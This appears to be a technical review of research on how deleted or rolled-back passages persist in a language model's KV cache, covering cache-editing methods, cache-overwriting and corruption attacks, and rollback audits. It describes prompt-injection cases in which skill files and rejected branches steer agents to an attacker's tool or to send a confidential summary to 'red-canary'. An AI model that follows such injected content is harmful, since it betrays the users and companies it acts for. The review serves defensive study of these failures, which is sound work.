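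The benefit differs between models. In a related experiment with stored facts about a user, refreshing the changed fact and letting the model reason gave the right answer 92% of the time for Qwen3-1.7B, 99% for the 4B model and 100% for the 14B model. On Llama-3.1-8B, this method worked significantly worse than appending an explicit correction.

Reasoning may not protect the model after a deletion. In these experiments, the context contained the correct value. When an application deletes a hostile passage, nothing replaces it, so the model may have no correct statement to return to.

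### Does the account hold outside Li's prompts?

Li built most of the test prompts from templates, with one rule, one changeable field and up to thirty irrelevant rules. Li ran the detailed tests on open models of 4 to 9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Refreshing the field alone still recovered almost nothing when the answer took two steps of lookup (−0.012 to 0.006) or when the prompt used ordinary conversational wording (−0.012 to 0.054).

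The exception was a question that asked for the field's value more or less word for word. For that question, refreshing the field recovered 0.25 to 0.63. This makes sense, because the model has nothing to work out in advance when the answer is written in the field.

A result for a larger model also qualifies the claim that the field itself contributes under 1% of the decision. Llama-3.1-70B was given a block of stored user facts just before the question and answered without reasoning. Refreshing only the changed fact recovered 0.55, recomputing 16 more tokens raised this to 0.84, and recomputing all later tokens gave 0.94. Li presents this as the same mechanism, and the steady rise is consistent with that, but the direct route accounted for about half of the decision here. Mistral-7B was also well above 1% in the main test, at 0.137.

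In Li's prompts, the final instruction was already in the cache when the field changed, and some of the positions with the largest effect were in that instruction, just before the answer. Entries so close to the output may hold a nearly final decision. An agent that loses a passage and then receives a new message would instead compute that message's entries after the loss.

Mao, Mackey and Lin (2026), in *Contiguity, Not Importance*, ran an independent test that avoids this problem because the model always processed the question after the edit. They inserted a synthetic record into about 5,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and then changed one value in it. Direct questions asked for the changed value, while derived questions needed a second step. For example, the record gives X the alias A, and a table below it lists 4471 for A and 8730 for B. The edit changes the alias to B but leaves the table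 unchanged, and the question then asks for the value that belongs to X's alias.

Every method that refreshed the edited words recovered 0.98 to 1.00 on direct questions. On derived questions, however, refreshing those words and 32 random later tokens recovered only 0.004 to 0.078 across Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B. So the stale entries of an unchanged table were enough to preserve the old answer, even though the question was new and the alias was correct. These results strongly support Li's main claim and explain the exception for near-verbatim lookup.

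The support does not extend to the role of punctuation. When Mao and colleagues used the same 32-token budget for delimiters and other structural tokens, they recovered 0.126 on Llama and about 0.01 on the other two models. Ordinary content words in the table accounted for most of the effect. Li's prompts consist largely of rules that end in full stops, so the best place to store a conclusion may depend on the text.

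### Why a few positions can look more important than they are

Li's figure of 0.74 to 0.79 for eight positions comes from copying entries out of a clean cache. A real system has no clean cache to copy from, so it has to recompute the entries, which gives very different results.

Suppose an outdated passage has shifted the state of token A by 1.0, and a later token B attends to A with a weight of 0.5. B is then off by 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.5. Copying B's entry from a clean cache removes this error, but recomputing B in the stale cache reproduces it, because B still attends to the uncorrected A. Recomputation removes the error only if the system recomputes A first and then B.

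On the derived questions, Mao and colleagues copied clean entries into the eight positions that mattered most, which recovered 0.92 to 0.97. Recomputing the same positions recovered 0.21 on Llama and about 0.01 on Qwen and Mistral, and did worse than copying on every test item. Recomputing a continuous block of 32 tokens starting right after the edit recovered 0.94 to 1.01, because it rebuilt the whole chain in order. When the table was 250 tokens further on, outside the block, recovery fell to between 0.01 and 0.09.

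Copying therefore shows where clean information can change the decision, but it does not show that the other positions are free of the old influence. Li's attempts at selective recomputation fit this reading. Recomputing about four positions was enough for Qwen3-8B, but Qwen3-4B needed more than 64, even though the two models have almost the same results in the table above.

How much an entry changes is also a poor guide to its importance. When Li recomputed the 15% of tokens whose entries had changed most, the model chose the correct action with a probability of only 0.13. In *PatchKV*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how far the changes reach in three models of 9 to 70 billion parameters. When they edited the middle of a context, the old value vectors just after the edit had a cosine similarity of 0.68 to 0.75 to the correct ones, where 1 means the same direction. At the end of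 the context, the similarity was 0.97 to 0.99.

Some of those barely changed entries still mattered. Yang and colleagues repaired the region near the edit, then also repaired a few distant blocks that received a lot of attention. Adding these blocks raised the share of outputs that exactly matched a full recomputation by 10 to 14 percentage points, while adding the same number of random blocks gave no consistent gain. An exact match is a strict criterion, and a mismatched output need not contain anything from the old text. But the result means developers can't assume that entries far from a removed passage are harmless.

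### Punctuation, and the difference between reading and using

Researchers had noticed the role of punctuation before anyone connected it to cache editing. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, 2023) used short stories in which one person loves parties and another hates them, and had the model predict how one of them felt about an invitation. In Pythia-2.8b, an early open model, swapping the internal values of the phrases before the commas reduced the preference for the right answer by 38%. Swapping the values at the two commas alone reduced it by 37%, even though a comma has no sentiment of its own.

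The effect grew with distance. Tigges and colleagues inserted irrelevant text after each statement and compared the importance of the full stop with that of the phrase before it. The ratio rose from 0.29 with no extra text to 1.15 with 22 extra tokens. This is worrying for agents because thousands of tokens may separate a web page from the action it influences. It is unknown whether the trend continues over such distances.

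Other models use punctuation less. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, tested small models on logic questions after setting to zero either the states of full stops and question marks or the states of all other tokens. Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient for good performance in five of 12 layers in GPT-2, one of 24 in a DeepSeek model and none in Gemma. Setting states to zero may damage a model in unrelated ways, but together with those of Mao and colleagues, these results suggest that punctuation is one possible storage place among several.

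Work on rhyme shows why it is risky to infer from a probe where a model stores the information it uses. A model writing a couplet may select a rhyme before it begins the second line. *Where's the Plan?* (ICML 2026) found that a probe could read the future rhyme at the line break in all three model families tested. However, replacing the states at the line break changed the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B. The other models kept using the first line's rhyme word directly, and the information at the line break had almost no effect on what they wrote.

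*What's the plan?* (2026), a separate study with a similar title, reports that adding a steering signal at the end of the preceding line changes the later rhyme in many models. The two findings are compatible because a strong artificial signal shows that a model can respond to information at that position, while replacing the natural state tests whether it normally does, which is what matters for contamination.

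In Li's experiments, too, one internal feature separated the two conclusions perfectly, yet forcing it to the opposite value recovered almost none of the decision. Li had to change about ten features together to recover half. A monitoring tool that looks for a suspicious feature in the cache could therefore detect a stored conclusion without identifying what sustains it.

### Injected concepts

Unlike the tests above, which all change a piece of text, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, changed only the model's internal states. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and nine concepts, including cats, death and programming. For each concept, they prepared a vector that pushes the internal states towards it. They added the vector in 22 of the 64 layers while the model built the cache for a fixed first turn, then switched it off. In the second turn, they asked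 the model whether anyone had injected a concept.

The transcript was the same with and without the injection, so any difference in the answer must come from the cached entries of the first turn. Studies of memory files lack this fixed-token comparison. When the prompt included a document explaining how information can pass through the cache, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.8% to 39.9%. Without the document, the injection raised it only from 0.2% to 0.3%.

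The researchers also checked whether the injection merely disturbed the model.

- Random vectors of the same size raised the probability of "yes" by 0.24 percentage points on average, compared with 21.1 for concept vectors across the same prompts.
- Factual questions with clear answers shifted by less than 0.2 points. Questions based on common misconceptions shifted by up to 25.8 points, so the injection did affect some unrelated answers.
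- The model's states contained information about which concept it was. In the best of 24 prompt versions, a readout near the last layer gave 1.66 bits about the injected concept, out of a possible 3.17 for nine concepts.

The last point is the best evidence that cache entries carried specific content, because random disturbance could not identify one concept among nine. However, under that prompt, the readout was right almost every time for programming and never for cats or bread. The readout also came from an intermediate layer, and the signal weakened considerably before it reached the output.

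Two larger models also showed some effect, but the prompt's role varied. The explanatory document that helped the 32B model made Llama-3.3-70B answer "yes" in 97% of cases without any injection.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues discuss whether this counts as introspection, but contamination requires only that the altered entries persist and that later tokens attend to them. The greater limitation is that the experiment added a concept vector to a third of the model's layers, which requires control of the model's computation. It therefore can't show that a passage of text would leave a comparable trace.

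The team also built the first turn's cache with a version of the model that fine-tuning had made misaligned, then let the original model continue from it. Answers to the question about injection moved by only 0.8 points, while answers to ambiguous control questions moved by 11.9 points. The misaligned model's cache clearly affected the original model, but the researchers do not interpret this as detection.

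### Overwritten and damaged caches

In *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?*, Ganesh, Iyer and Sankar Ananthan (2025) introduced HistorySwap, an attack that overwrites part of a running cache. They asked four Qwen3 models to explain how to make espresso. Partway through the answer, they replaced the most recent 25%, 50% or 75% of the cache with entries from a session about the life cycle of stars. They tested 324 configurations in all, varying the timing and size of the swap, the output length and the layers affected.

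The topic changed in 64 configurations, or about 20%, and in all of them the swap covered every layer. Swaps limited to the first or last quarter of the layers never changed it. Multiplying the listed settings gives 108 full-layer configurations, so the success rate among those would be 59%.

Three runs with Qwen3-8B differed only in how much was swapped. With 25% replaced, the model kept writing about coffee for roughly 800 tokens and then switched to stars. With 75% replaced, it switched to stars immediately but still produced a table of espresso variables near the end. With 50% replaced, it repeated strings such as "1000" until it reached the length limit.

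The first two outcomes show that cache entries carried content, because nothing in the visible text mentioned stars. The third shows only disruption. Single runs like these can't establish how the size of the swap affects the damage, because the damage did not increase steadily with size and the models chose their words with some randomness. Ganesh and colleagues used only this one pair of topics.

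The swap replaced the most recent entries, so the original request for an explanation of espresso was still in the cache. The table may have survived because the model used that request again, although Ganesh and colleagues conclude that the model fixes its overall plan early.

We also learn little from the experiment about the indirect route. According to the published procedure, the inserted block starts at the beginning of the star session, so it should include the entries for the request to explain a star's life cycle. The model could attend to that request directly, much as if someone had typed it. The case is unusual because the request did not appear in the transcript.

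Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Can Transformer Memory Be Corrupted?*, damaged cached keys without trying to insert any content. Their method, Malicious Token Injection, adds random noise to the keys, sets them to zero or rotates them. If $\delta$ is the change to a key, the attention score changes by at most

$$\left|\frac{q\cdot(k+\delta)}{\sqrt d}-\frac{q\cdot k}{\sqrt d}\right|\le\frac{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sqrt d},$$

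so small changes to keys have a limited effect on the scores within one head. The paper states a similar limit for the model's output, but that does not follow, because large value vectors and later layers can amplify the change.

Strong damage greatly reduced performance on some tasks. On SQuAD, where the model finds an answer in a passage, the F1 score (a measure of overlap with the correct answer) fell from 77.4 to 7.2. On sentiment classification, accuracy fell by over 23%. Mild damage did not change the success rates of simple agents.

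The tests of defences are uninformative. The mild attack did not lower the scores of GPT-2 and LLaMA-2, and both models scored 60% with and without each defence. Gemma scored 0% even without an attack, which Hossain and colleagues attribute to a mismatch between its tokenizer and the task's labels.

All of these results are cases of disruption. They show that a model depends on accurate keys, but random noise contains no instruction or fact that a later answer could reproduce.

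## What remains after a passage is deleted from the cache?

Deleting a passage's own entries often leaves enough influence in later entries to change what the model does. In one test, researchers deleted a malicious file's entries from the cache of Qwen3-8B, and the model still chose the attacker's tool in 53 of 100 cases. The test included only cases in which the attack had worked before the deletion, so 53% is not the rate for all attempted attacks. Recomputing the later entries without the passage solves the problem completely, and the only reason to try anything else is the amount of computation this requires.

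### The price of recomputation

Suppose an agent's history is 20,000 tokens long, and the application wants to remove a 500-token tool result that begins right after token 5,000. The first 5,000 entries are still valid. The 14,500 tokens after the tool result need a new prefill, so the system recomputes 29 tokens for each one it removes. Each of them also attends to everything before it. Within one attention head, that takes

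$$\frac{19{,}500\cdot 19{,}501}{2}-\frac{5{,}000\cdot 5{,}001}{2}\approx 178\text{ million}$$

query-key comparisons, against 190 million for a fresh prefill of the whole edited history. Reusing the first 5,000 entries saves 26% of the tokens but only 7% of the comparisons.

If the tool result is instead the last thing in the history, no later entries depend on it, so the application can cut off the final 500 entries and the remaining 19,500 are exact. The remaining entries are also exact if the application rolls the agent back to a point before the tool result and discards everything since. Removing a bad passage therefore takes much less computation if it is caught early.

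Ramesh (2026), in *Exact Record Omission in Delta Attention*, measured how the reprocessing time after a deletion depends on the deleted record's position, using Kimi Linear, a 48-billion-parameter model, and a context of 128 records. Removing the oldest record required 6.70 seconds of reprocessing, almost as long as a full rebuild (6.77 seconds). Removing the newest record required none. Because Kimi Linear is a hybrid with a recurrent state, Ramesh had to return to a saved checkpoint. Keeping only every sixteenth checkpoint reduced storage from 5.22 to 0.36 GiB and raised the estimated average time from 3.49 to 3.89 seconds.

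### Five methods

Li and colleagues compared five ways to erase a passage that the model has already processed:

- **Full recomputation** reruns prefill on everything after the passage.
- **Delete-and-shift** drops the passage's entries and rotates the later keys to their new positions. The later entries otherwise stay as they were.
- **An instruction** tells the model to ignore the passage, and the cache stays unchanged.
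- **Partial recomputation** reruns prefill on 15% of the later tokens, either directly after the passage or at the end of the context, close to the question.
- **KVEraser** replaces the passage's entries with a learned block of the same length.

A copy of the model with a small add-on builds the block. It processes the passage using the cache of the preceding text and outputs new keys and values for the passage's positions. Li and colleagues trained the add-on so that the original model, working from the patched cache, would write the same continuation as it does from the clean text. They used about 80,000 general examples and 11,500 from the tasks below.

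The block is meant to cancel the effect of the later entries, which remain contaminated. In the two-layer example from earlier, a stale suffix entry added 0.5 to a new token's output, so a block that contributes −0.5 would restore the correct total. But another token might attend less to the stale entry, receive only 0.3 from it, and need a correction of −0.3. A single set of keys and values has to supply the right correction for every later query, and nothing guarantees that it will do so for queries unlike those in training.

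### Three tests

In the number task, long filler text contains two sentences that give different "magic numbers" for the same key. After the method erases the earlier sentence, the model has to report only the later number. Li and colleagues ran 100 examples at each of six context lengths from 1K to 32K tokens.

The question-answering task uses long documents with a misleading 100-token passage from Wikipedia inserted. Its 822 test questions come from three datasets not used in training, with median contexts of about 5,000 to 6,700 tokens. The tool task has 100 examples with a median context of 10,870 tokens. In each example, an imported skill file contains an instruction to pick a particular wrong tool.

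The table shows the percentage of answers that were exactly correct. The number columns are for Llama-3.1-8B, and the other two are for Qwen3-8B. The Qwen3-8B scores were calculated from the published failure counts.

| Method | Numbers, 1K | Numbers, 32K | Questions | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete-and-shift | 0% | 3% | 60% | 28% |
| Instruction | 5% | 51% | 24% | 62% |
| Recompute 15% after the passage | 22% | 29% | 80% | 42% |
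| Recompute 15% at the end | 26% | 27% | 60% | 55% |
| KVEraser | 100% | 100% | 89% | 86% |

Full recomputation got every number right. It should also be right nearly every time on the other two tasks, because Li and colleagues kept only examples that the model solved from the clean text.

KVEraser's speed advantage over full recomputation grows with context length. On Llama, the entire number test took 18 seconds with KVEraser and 21 with full recomputation at 1K tokens, and 32 and 664 seconds at 32K. These times include writing the answer but not the original prefill. Delete-and-shift took 80 seconds at 32K, even though it edits the cache more simply than KVEraser. When erasure fails, the model often writes a longer, wrong answer, which adds to the measured time.

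The instruction may have scored poorly on questions partly because of its wording. For the question and number tasks, it quotes the text that the model should ignore, which puts that text into the context a second time, right before the question. For the tool task, it only names the file. As contexts got longer, Llama followed the instruction better, while Qwen followed it less well and increasingly reported both numbers.

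### What the failures say about the indirect route

Delete-and-shift closes the direct route, so its failures may be evidence for the indirect one, though the lowest scores are the least convincing evidence. Li and colleagues read delete-and-shift's wrong answers on the number task and found that they usually contained the correct number plus others that appeared in neither sentence. The cache was clearly damaged, but the extra numbers were not the deleted one. Perhaps the later entries recorded that there had been two numbers, but not which ones.

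On the tool task, the errors suggest that the deleted text still influenced the model's choices. Of the 72 wrong choices after delete-and-shift, 53 were the attacker's tool, 16 were other tools from the catalogue and 3 were invented names. General damage should have spread the errors more evenly. However, the attacker's tool may resemble the right one. In one published example, both tools search for jokes, and a model impaired by the deletion might mix them up even if nothing remained of the skill file. The comparison did not include deleting a harmless file of the same length, which would have tested this.

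For the questions, Li and colleagues also sorted errors by whether the answer relied on the inserted passage. About 20% of all answers still relied on it after delete-and-shift, compared with 7% after recomputing the 15% directly after the passage and 6% with KVEraser. Recomputing the last 15% was no better than delete-and-shift on the questions, but on the tool task it worked better than recomputing the 15% directly after the passage. Mao and colleagues' results suggest this is because a recomputed block helps only if it covers the entries that carry the influence, and their location depends on the text.

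Li and colleagues also applied a second filter to all the question and tool examples, keeping only those in which the inserted text turned a correct answer into a wrong one or made the model switch to the attacker's tool. Suppose a skill file succeeds on 10% of ordinary tasks. If the selected examples are typical of those successes, the file would still control about 5% of all tasks after delete-and-shift. The study does not establish how often skill files succeed on ordinary tasks in practice.

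### How much can later entries retain?

Cai and Cai (2026), in *Compute Globally, Materialize Locally*, ran an experiment that rules out general damage as the explanation. An early message states that register S is online, and a later one states only that register M mirrors S. They deleted the first message's cache entries, kept the second's, and asked for the state of M, then repeated the test with S offline. The remaining tokens and positions were identical in both runs, so only the deleted message could account for a consistent difference between the answers.

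On Qwen3-8B, the answer followed the deleted value in 99 pairs and the opposite value in none, excluding pairs in which both runs gave the same answer. In a larger replication, the answer depended on the deleted message in 131 of 256 pairs, or about half, and followed the deleted value in 130 and the opposite value in none. The corresponding splits were 90 to 1 on Ministral-3-8B and 80 to 0 on Gemma-4-12B. These results are the clearest evidence that deletion can leave specific content behind in an unmodified model.

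Qwen3-8B could retrieve very little of the deleted information. With two possible values, it was right 93% of the time, against 50% by chance. With four, it was right 22% of the time, which is no better than guessing, and with eight, 16%. It never recovered a three-digit number in 192 attempts, which fits the stray numbers in Li and colleagues' test. A choice between tools may be more like an online/offline state than a number, but nobody has tested this directly.

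The wording of the kept message also affected whether the model could recover the deleted result. When the message said that an alert flag "was made consistent with" a check result, Qwen3-8B recovered that result 94% of the time. With "was written from", it did so 52% of the time, which is about chance. A linear probe could read the state from the kept entries almost perfectly with either wording, and it could also read the four-way and eight-way values. The entries therefore contain information that the model did not use in these tests but might use if asked a different question.

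Cai and Cai tested later mentions from recorded long-term conversations, withholding every message that stated the answer. They found no detectable benefit from the original cache entries over freshly computed ones. Their positive control, a message written specifically to carry the value, showed a small effect.

They also examined 247 recorded runs in which an agent used tools to answer questions. After they dropped the tool output where the answer first appeared, the agent still produced the answer in 242 runs. In 232 of these, the answer survived as text elsewhere, often because the agent had written it down. What remained in the cache raised the log-odds of the right answer by 1.35, while supplying the original tool output raised them by 32.3. In ordinary agent histories, copies in the text probably matter much more than what remains in the cache. This may not hold for attacks, because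 these runs had no attacker and a hostile instruction differs from a fact that the agent looks up later.

Explicitly updating the value in a later message also helps. The model then gave the new value in all 96 tests. When recomputation is impractical and a correct version exists, stating the correct version may therefore work better than silently deleting the wrong one.

### Suppressing an answer and restoring the state

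A model can stop repeating a deleted passage even though its memory still differs from that of a model that never read it. Research on forgetting shows that this difference can be large.

Instructions to forget mostly affect what the model says. *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (2024) trained models to withhold facts on request, and found that their internal states still pointed to the answer until the last layer. Models without this training often don't withhold the fact. In the Kimi Linear experiments, Ramesh told the model to forget a code in a record, and it still gave the code in 33 of 40 contexts.

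Removing entries works better. Ramesh (2026), in *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, modified the 4B version of Google's Gemma 3 so that its long-range attention layers could exclude every entry belonging to a chosen exchange. In one conversation, a user gave a mortgage pre-approval of \$350,000 and later updated it to \$400,000. After Ramesh deleted the update, the model answered \$350,000, as it did when the cache was rebuilt without the update.

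Across 96 histories, the model disclosed the deleted answer 15 times after the cache was edited, 13 times after it was rebuilt without the passage, and 54 times when the model was only told to forget. The model can still disclose an answer after a rebuild, because the remaining text may support it or the model may guess it. The disclosure rate was 2.1 percentage points higher after editing than after rebuilding, with a 95% interval from 0.0 to 5.2, so the edited cache came close to a clean one on this measure.

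An edited memory was easier to distinguish from one that had never held the record when the probabilities the model assigned to its answers were visible. Ramesh measured this using AUC, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. The median over 16 records was about 0.67, and all 16 were above 0.5. In a small pilot, the edit left a trace of its own by making the deleted answer less likely than if the model had never seen it.

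With Kimi Linear, masking the record's attention entries stopped all 40 direct disclosures, but the AUC was still 0.740. To exploit the remaining signal, an attacker would need to already suspect the right code and have access to the probabilities. Much of that signal may come from the recurrent layers, which the masking did not cover, so the AUC is not a measure of KV cache contamination.

Ramesh also tried to subtract the record's effect from the recurrent state. The method saves the change the record makes to the state right after the model reads it, carries that change forward through later updates, and then subtracts it. After 4,096 more tokens, the state differed from a clean one by 4.5% without the correction and by 4.4% with it. By then, nearly all of the difference came from later tokens that the model had processed differently because of the record. Subtraction leaves this indirect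 effect in place, much as deleting a passage from a KV cache does. Recomputing the first half of the later text and correcting for the rest still left 56% of the difference.

Going back to a checkpoint and replaying all the later text worked in all 80 contexts. Every stored number that Ramesh checked was identical to the one in a model that had never read the record.

Local edits aren't necessarily faster, either. On Gemma, an unoptimised version of the edit took about 25 seconds, while rebuilding the unmodified model's cache took 0.7 seconds. Architectures different from those of existing models could avoid the choice between speed and exactness. *Memory as a cache* (2026) describes models in which deleting a block leaves exactly the memory that would exist without it. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model and the longest contexts, deleting a block and generating text took about 0.13 seconds,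 compared with 14 to 30 seconds for an ordinary transformer that recomputed its later entries.

KVEraser restores the model's behaviour but leaves the cached state contaminated. That may be good enough for a stale fact in a document. For an injected instruction, it is a weaker guarantee than recomputation, because the tests cover only certain kinds of question and the model still chose the attacker's tool in 14 of 100 cases.

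Keeping a deleted passage's influence is sometimes useful. A coding agent, for example, may drop correct and useful tool outputs because they take up space. *Leyline* (Ma, Eitzinger and Köstler, 2026) presents a cache-editing interface with one mode for keeping the influence and another for removing it. The AMORTIZE mode replaces a passage with a short stub and adjusts the positions of later entries, but otherwise keeps those entries, including the old passage's influence on them. In tests with prompts of about 17,000 tokens, it raised the share of reused cache by 11.2 percentage points and saved up to 241 milliseconds per request. The FORGET mode, for sensitive or misleading content, runs prefill again from the point of the edit.

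According to Ma and colleagues, agent software in production currently reruns prefill after every deletion, which leaves no trace of the deleted passage in the cache. With an interface like theirs, the developer would have to request the rerun explicitly, because the default is AMORTIZE.

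## Can a rejected branch still steer an agent?

A rejected branch can still steer an agent if the application removes it from the transcript but continues from the cache that the model built while processing it. In the main test, this mistake changed the agent's decision in 25 of 63 cases, and rebuilding the cache from the remaining text corrected all 25. The agents were open models working on a scripted task, so the figure is weak evidence of how often deployed agents fail.

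Agents often take tentative steps. A research agent may open a web page, decide it is useless and go back. These steps form a branch. An application that rejects a branch performs a rollback, which removes everything after the last committed point from the message list.

Whether the model can still access a rejected branch depends on the cache. Some applications keep a reference to the session's cache (a retained handle) and send the model only the new tokens on each turn. If a rollback removes the branch from the message list but not from that cache, the model can still attend to the branch when it processes the next message.

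Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, call the missing property rollback consistency and split it into two conditions. Let $x^*$ be the committed transcript and $C'$ the cache after the rollback. The first condition is about the cache itself:

$$C' = KV(x^*).$$

The second is about what the agent does. If $f$ gives the agent's action for a cache and a new message $u$, then

$$f(C',u)=f(KV(x^*),u)$$

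should hold for every message that leads to a protected action, such as a payment. The first condition guarantees the second, apart from rounding. The reverse is not true, because a model may hold the rejected branch in its cache and still make the right decision.

A rollback is also easier to get right than removing a passage from the middle of a context, because the application doesn't need to keep anything that came after the branch.

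### One decision, four arms

In Zhang and Yang's main task, an agent must send a confidential company summary to the recipient named in its policy, "finance-desk". In the branch that the application later rejects, the agent reads something naming another recipient, "red-canary". The final message asks it to choose a recipient and send the summary.

A retrieved document, a tool result or a user message carried the wrong name. The wording was neutral (it only stated a recipient), suggestive (it recommended the name as the default) or imperative (it ordered the agent to use the name despite earlier defaults). Seven models, three carriers and three wordings give 63 combinations, called cells.

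Take the cell with Granite-3.3-8B, a tool result and neutral wording. The agent reads its policy and task, then looks up the recipient in a directory, which returns "red-canary". The application rejects the lookup and deletes it from the transcript. Zhang and Yang compared four versions, or arms, of what happens next:

| Arm | What the model has processed | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Stale | Policy, task and lookup in the old cache, then the final message | red-canary |
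| Fresh | Policy and task in a rebuilt cache, then the final message | finance-desk |
| Cold | Policy, task and final message in a single pass | finance-desk |
| Text present | Policy, task, lookup and final message in a single pass | red-canary |

The important comparison is between the stale and fresh arms. The application sends the same tokens for the final message in both arms, and the audit checks in every cell that these tokens match and do not include the attacker's name. Any difference in the choice must therefore come from the cache. Zhang and Yang call this a same-token, different-cache audit.

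### Results by model and wording

A cell counts as flipped if the agent picks the attacker's recipient with the old cache and the approved one with a clean cache. The models always chose the most likely token, so each cell has one fixed outcome. The table also includes a second benchmark, which tested five of the models on 45 cells each, covering messages, payments, emails, file deletions and credential uploads.

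| Model | Main test, flips out of 9 | Five actions, flips out of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 9 | 40 |
| GLM-4-9B | 9 | 42 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 6 | 35 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0 | 0 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0 | not tested |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 0 | not tested |

With a fresh cache, no cell flipped in either test.

Model size does not explain the pattern, since an 8-billion-parameter model never flipped and a 14-billion-parameter one did. Nine cells are also too few to establish much. Qwen2.5-14B flipped only once in the main test but in about a quarter of cells in the second. Phi-4 and Seed-OSS had no flips in nine cells each, but they might well have some on a different task.

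Stronger wording helped the attacker somewhat. Neutral wording flipped 7 of 21 cells, suggestive wording 8 and imperative wording 10. All of the difference comes from Granite and Qwen, because the other five models flipped either every time or never. The branch does not need to contain a command, since neutral wording also flipped cells. But even the neutral version stated a recipient for the task, which gave the model a direct alternative to the policy. The audit did not test an incidental mention of the name, which would be a weaker influence.

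Tool results flipped 10 cells, compared with 8 for user messages and 7 for retrieved documents. Models may give more weight to tool results, but the attacker's name appeared twice in the tool result and once in each of the other two carriers, so repetition could also explain the difference.

Zhang and Yang also checked whether the effect depends on always choosing the most likely token. They drew 20 samples for each of the nine cells with Phi-3.5-mini, using the same random numbers for the stale and fresh arms. With the stale cache, the model chose the attacker's recipient in all 180 samples at a temperature of 0.3, which adds a little randomness, and in 178 of 180 at 0.7. With the fresh cache, it never did. This rules out lucky tie-breaking for Phi-3.5-mini, but a borderline model such as Granite would have been a harder test, because Phi-3.5-mini had already flipped in every cell.

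### What the old cache contributes

The stale arm matched the text-present arm in all 63 cells. The design makes this almost inevitable, because both arms give the model the same tokens in the same order: policy, task, branch and final message. The stale arm processes them in two passes and the text-present arm in one, so only rounding could make the outcomes differ. The fresh and cold arms are equivalent in the same way.

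The experiment compares how the models behave when they can read the rejected text and when they cannot. The rate of 25 in 63 is how often these models follow this prompt injection when they can read it. Results differ between models because the models differ in their resistance to ordinary prompt injection, and the rollback did not protect the susceptible ones.

This also limits what the audit adds to the evidence on indirect influence. The old cache still holds the rejected text's own entries, so the model can attend to them directly, unlike in the deletion experiments with KVEraser. Zhang and Yang's result shows a synchronisation failure, in which the transcript and the cache contain different conversations.

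It is still contamination in the strict sense, since text outside the authorised transcript changed the cache. It also isolates the cache's effect unusually well, because the committed transcript contains nothing that the agent wrote as a result of the branch. The entire difference of 40 percentage points between the stale and fresh arms therefore comes from the cache.

The old cache places the final message after a longer context than the fresh one does, and the extra distance from the policy might affect the decision. To test this, Zhang and Yang replaced only the attacker's name in the branch with the same number of filler tokens, so the cache kept its length and every other token kept its position. The number of flips fell from 25 to 0. The same control on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model (one that uses only part of its network for each token), reduced the flips from 9 of 9 to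 0 of 9.

The control confirms that the branch's content matters, but it would have been very surprising for a model to write "red-canary" if that name appeared nowhere in its context, whatever the context's length. A stricter control would keep the name in the branch but give the agent no reason to use it, for example by listing it as the recipient of an unrelated document. That would show whether the models follow the branch's content or merely pick up a name from it.

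### From a test script to ordinary software

The basic audit builds its caches by hand, so it can't show that a real application would end up in this state. Zhang and Yang therefore repeated it in three more realistic settings.

They first wrote a small session application with separate functions for starting a session, exploring a branch, rejecting it and making the decision. When the rejection removed the branch from the transcript but kept the cache handle, 25 of 63 cells flipped, the same ones as before.

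They then reused the cache across turns using only the method documented in Hugging Face Transformers, a widely used library for running open models. The library returns a cache object after each turn, and the developer passes it back with the next message. Phi-3.5-mini and GLM-4-9B each flipped in 9 of 9 cells, while the DeepSeek model flipped in none. A developer can make the mistake just by deleting a message from a list and continuing with the previous turn's cache object.

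The third setting was LangGraph, a framework for building agents that saves the application's state after each step and can return to an earlier one. According to *Safe to Resume?* (2026), which compares 12 agent checkpoint systems by what a rollback restores, LangGraph keeps the state from before the chosen checkpoint and runs the later steps again, including their model and tool calls. The model works from the right text if the repeated call sends the full message list, but not if it sends only the new message and relies on an old cache.

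Zhang and Yang connected LangGraph to a cache of the second kind. In all 45 attack cells, they confirmed that the saved state contained the attacker's text before the rollback but not afterwards. The agent still chose the attacker's recipient in 25 of those cells, and each model's count matched its count in the main test. This test had fewer cells only because they left out Phi-4 and Seed-OSS, which had never flipped. In 45 control cells, where the rejected branch named the approved recipient, nothing went wrong.

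LangGraph worked as intended, since it is designed to manage the application's state and not a model's cache. The experiment shows that a developer can use a rollback function that works correctly and still fail to roll back the agent completely, because the model's cache is retained. It does not show that LangGraph applications are generally vulnerable, because the researchers supplied the retained cache themselves.

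Some evidence comes from software that the researchers did not write. In a follow-up paper, *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) replayed the code of an archived chat application built on ChatGLM2-6B, an older open model. Deleting a turn removed it from the visible conversation and the stored history but left the cache unchanged. In all nine runs, the keys and values that the model read after the deletion were identical to those of the deleted branch.

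Emptying the cache removed the deleted turn, but it also removed the turns that the user wanted to keep. The application relied on the cache for the conversation history, so it sent the model only the current message. Rebuilding the prompt and the cache from the remaining turns worked in all six test conditions.

The same study tested the checkpoint function of Cline, a coding agent, and found that it behaved correctly in all five checks. Two applications are too few to establish how common the fault is, but the old chat application shows that it occurs outside a laboratory script.

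### A warning in the prompt

Zhang and Yang added instructions to the system prompt telling the agent to ignore rejected content and deliver only to the approved recipient. Across the five models in the LangGraph test, these instructions reduced the flips from 25 to 14 of 45 cells. Phi-3.5-mini improved from 9 flips to 2 and Granite from 6 to 2. GLM-4-9B still flipped in all nine cells, and Qwen2.5-14B in the one cell where it had flipped before.

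Zhang and Yang explain the failure by noting that nothing in the cache marks the branch as rejected, so the model can't tell which content the warning refers to. This is a good reason not to rely on such a warning, but it does not fully explain the result, because GLM-4-9B disregarded the order to use only the approved recipient, which was clear without any such label.

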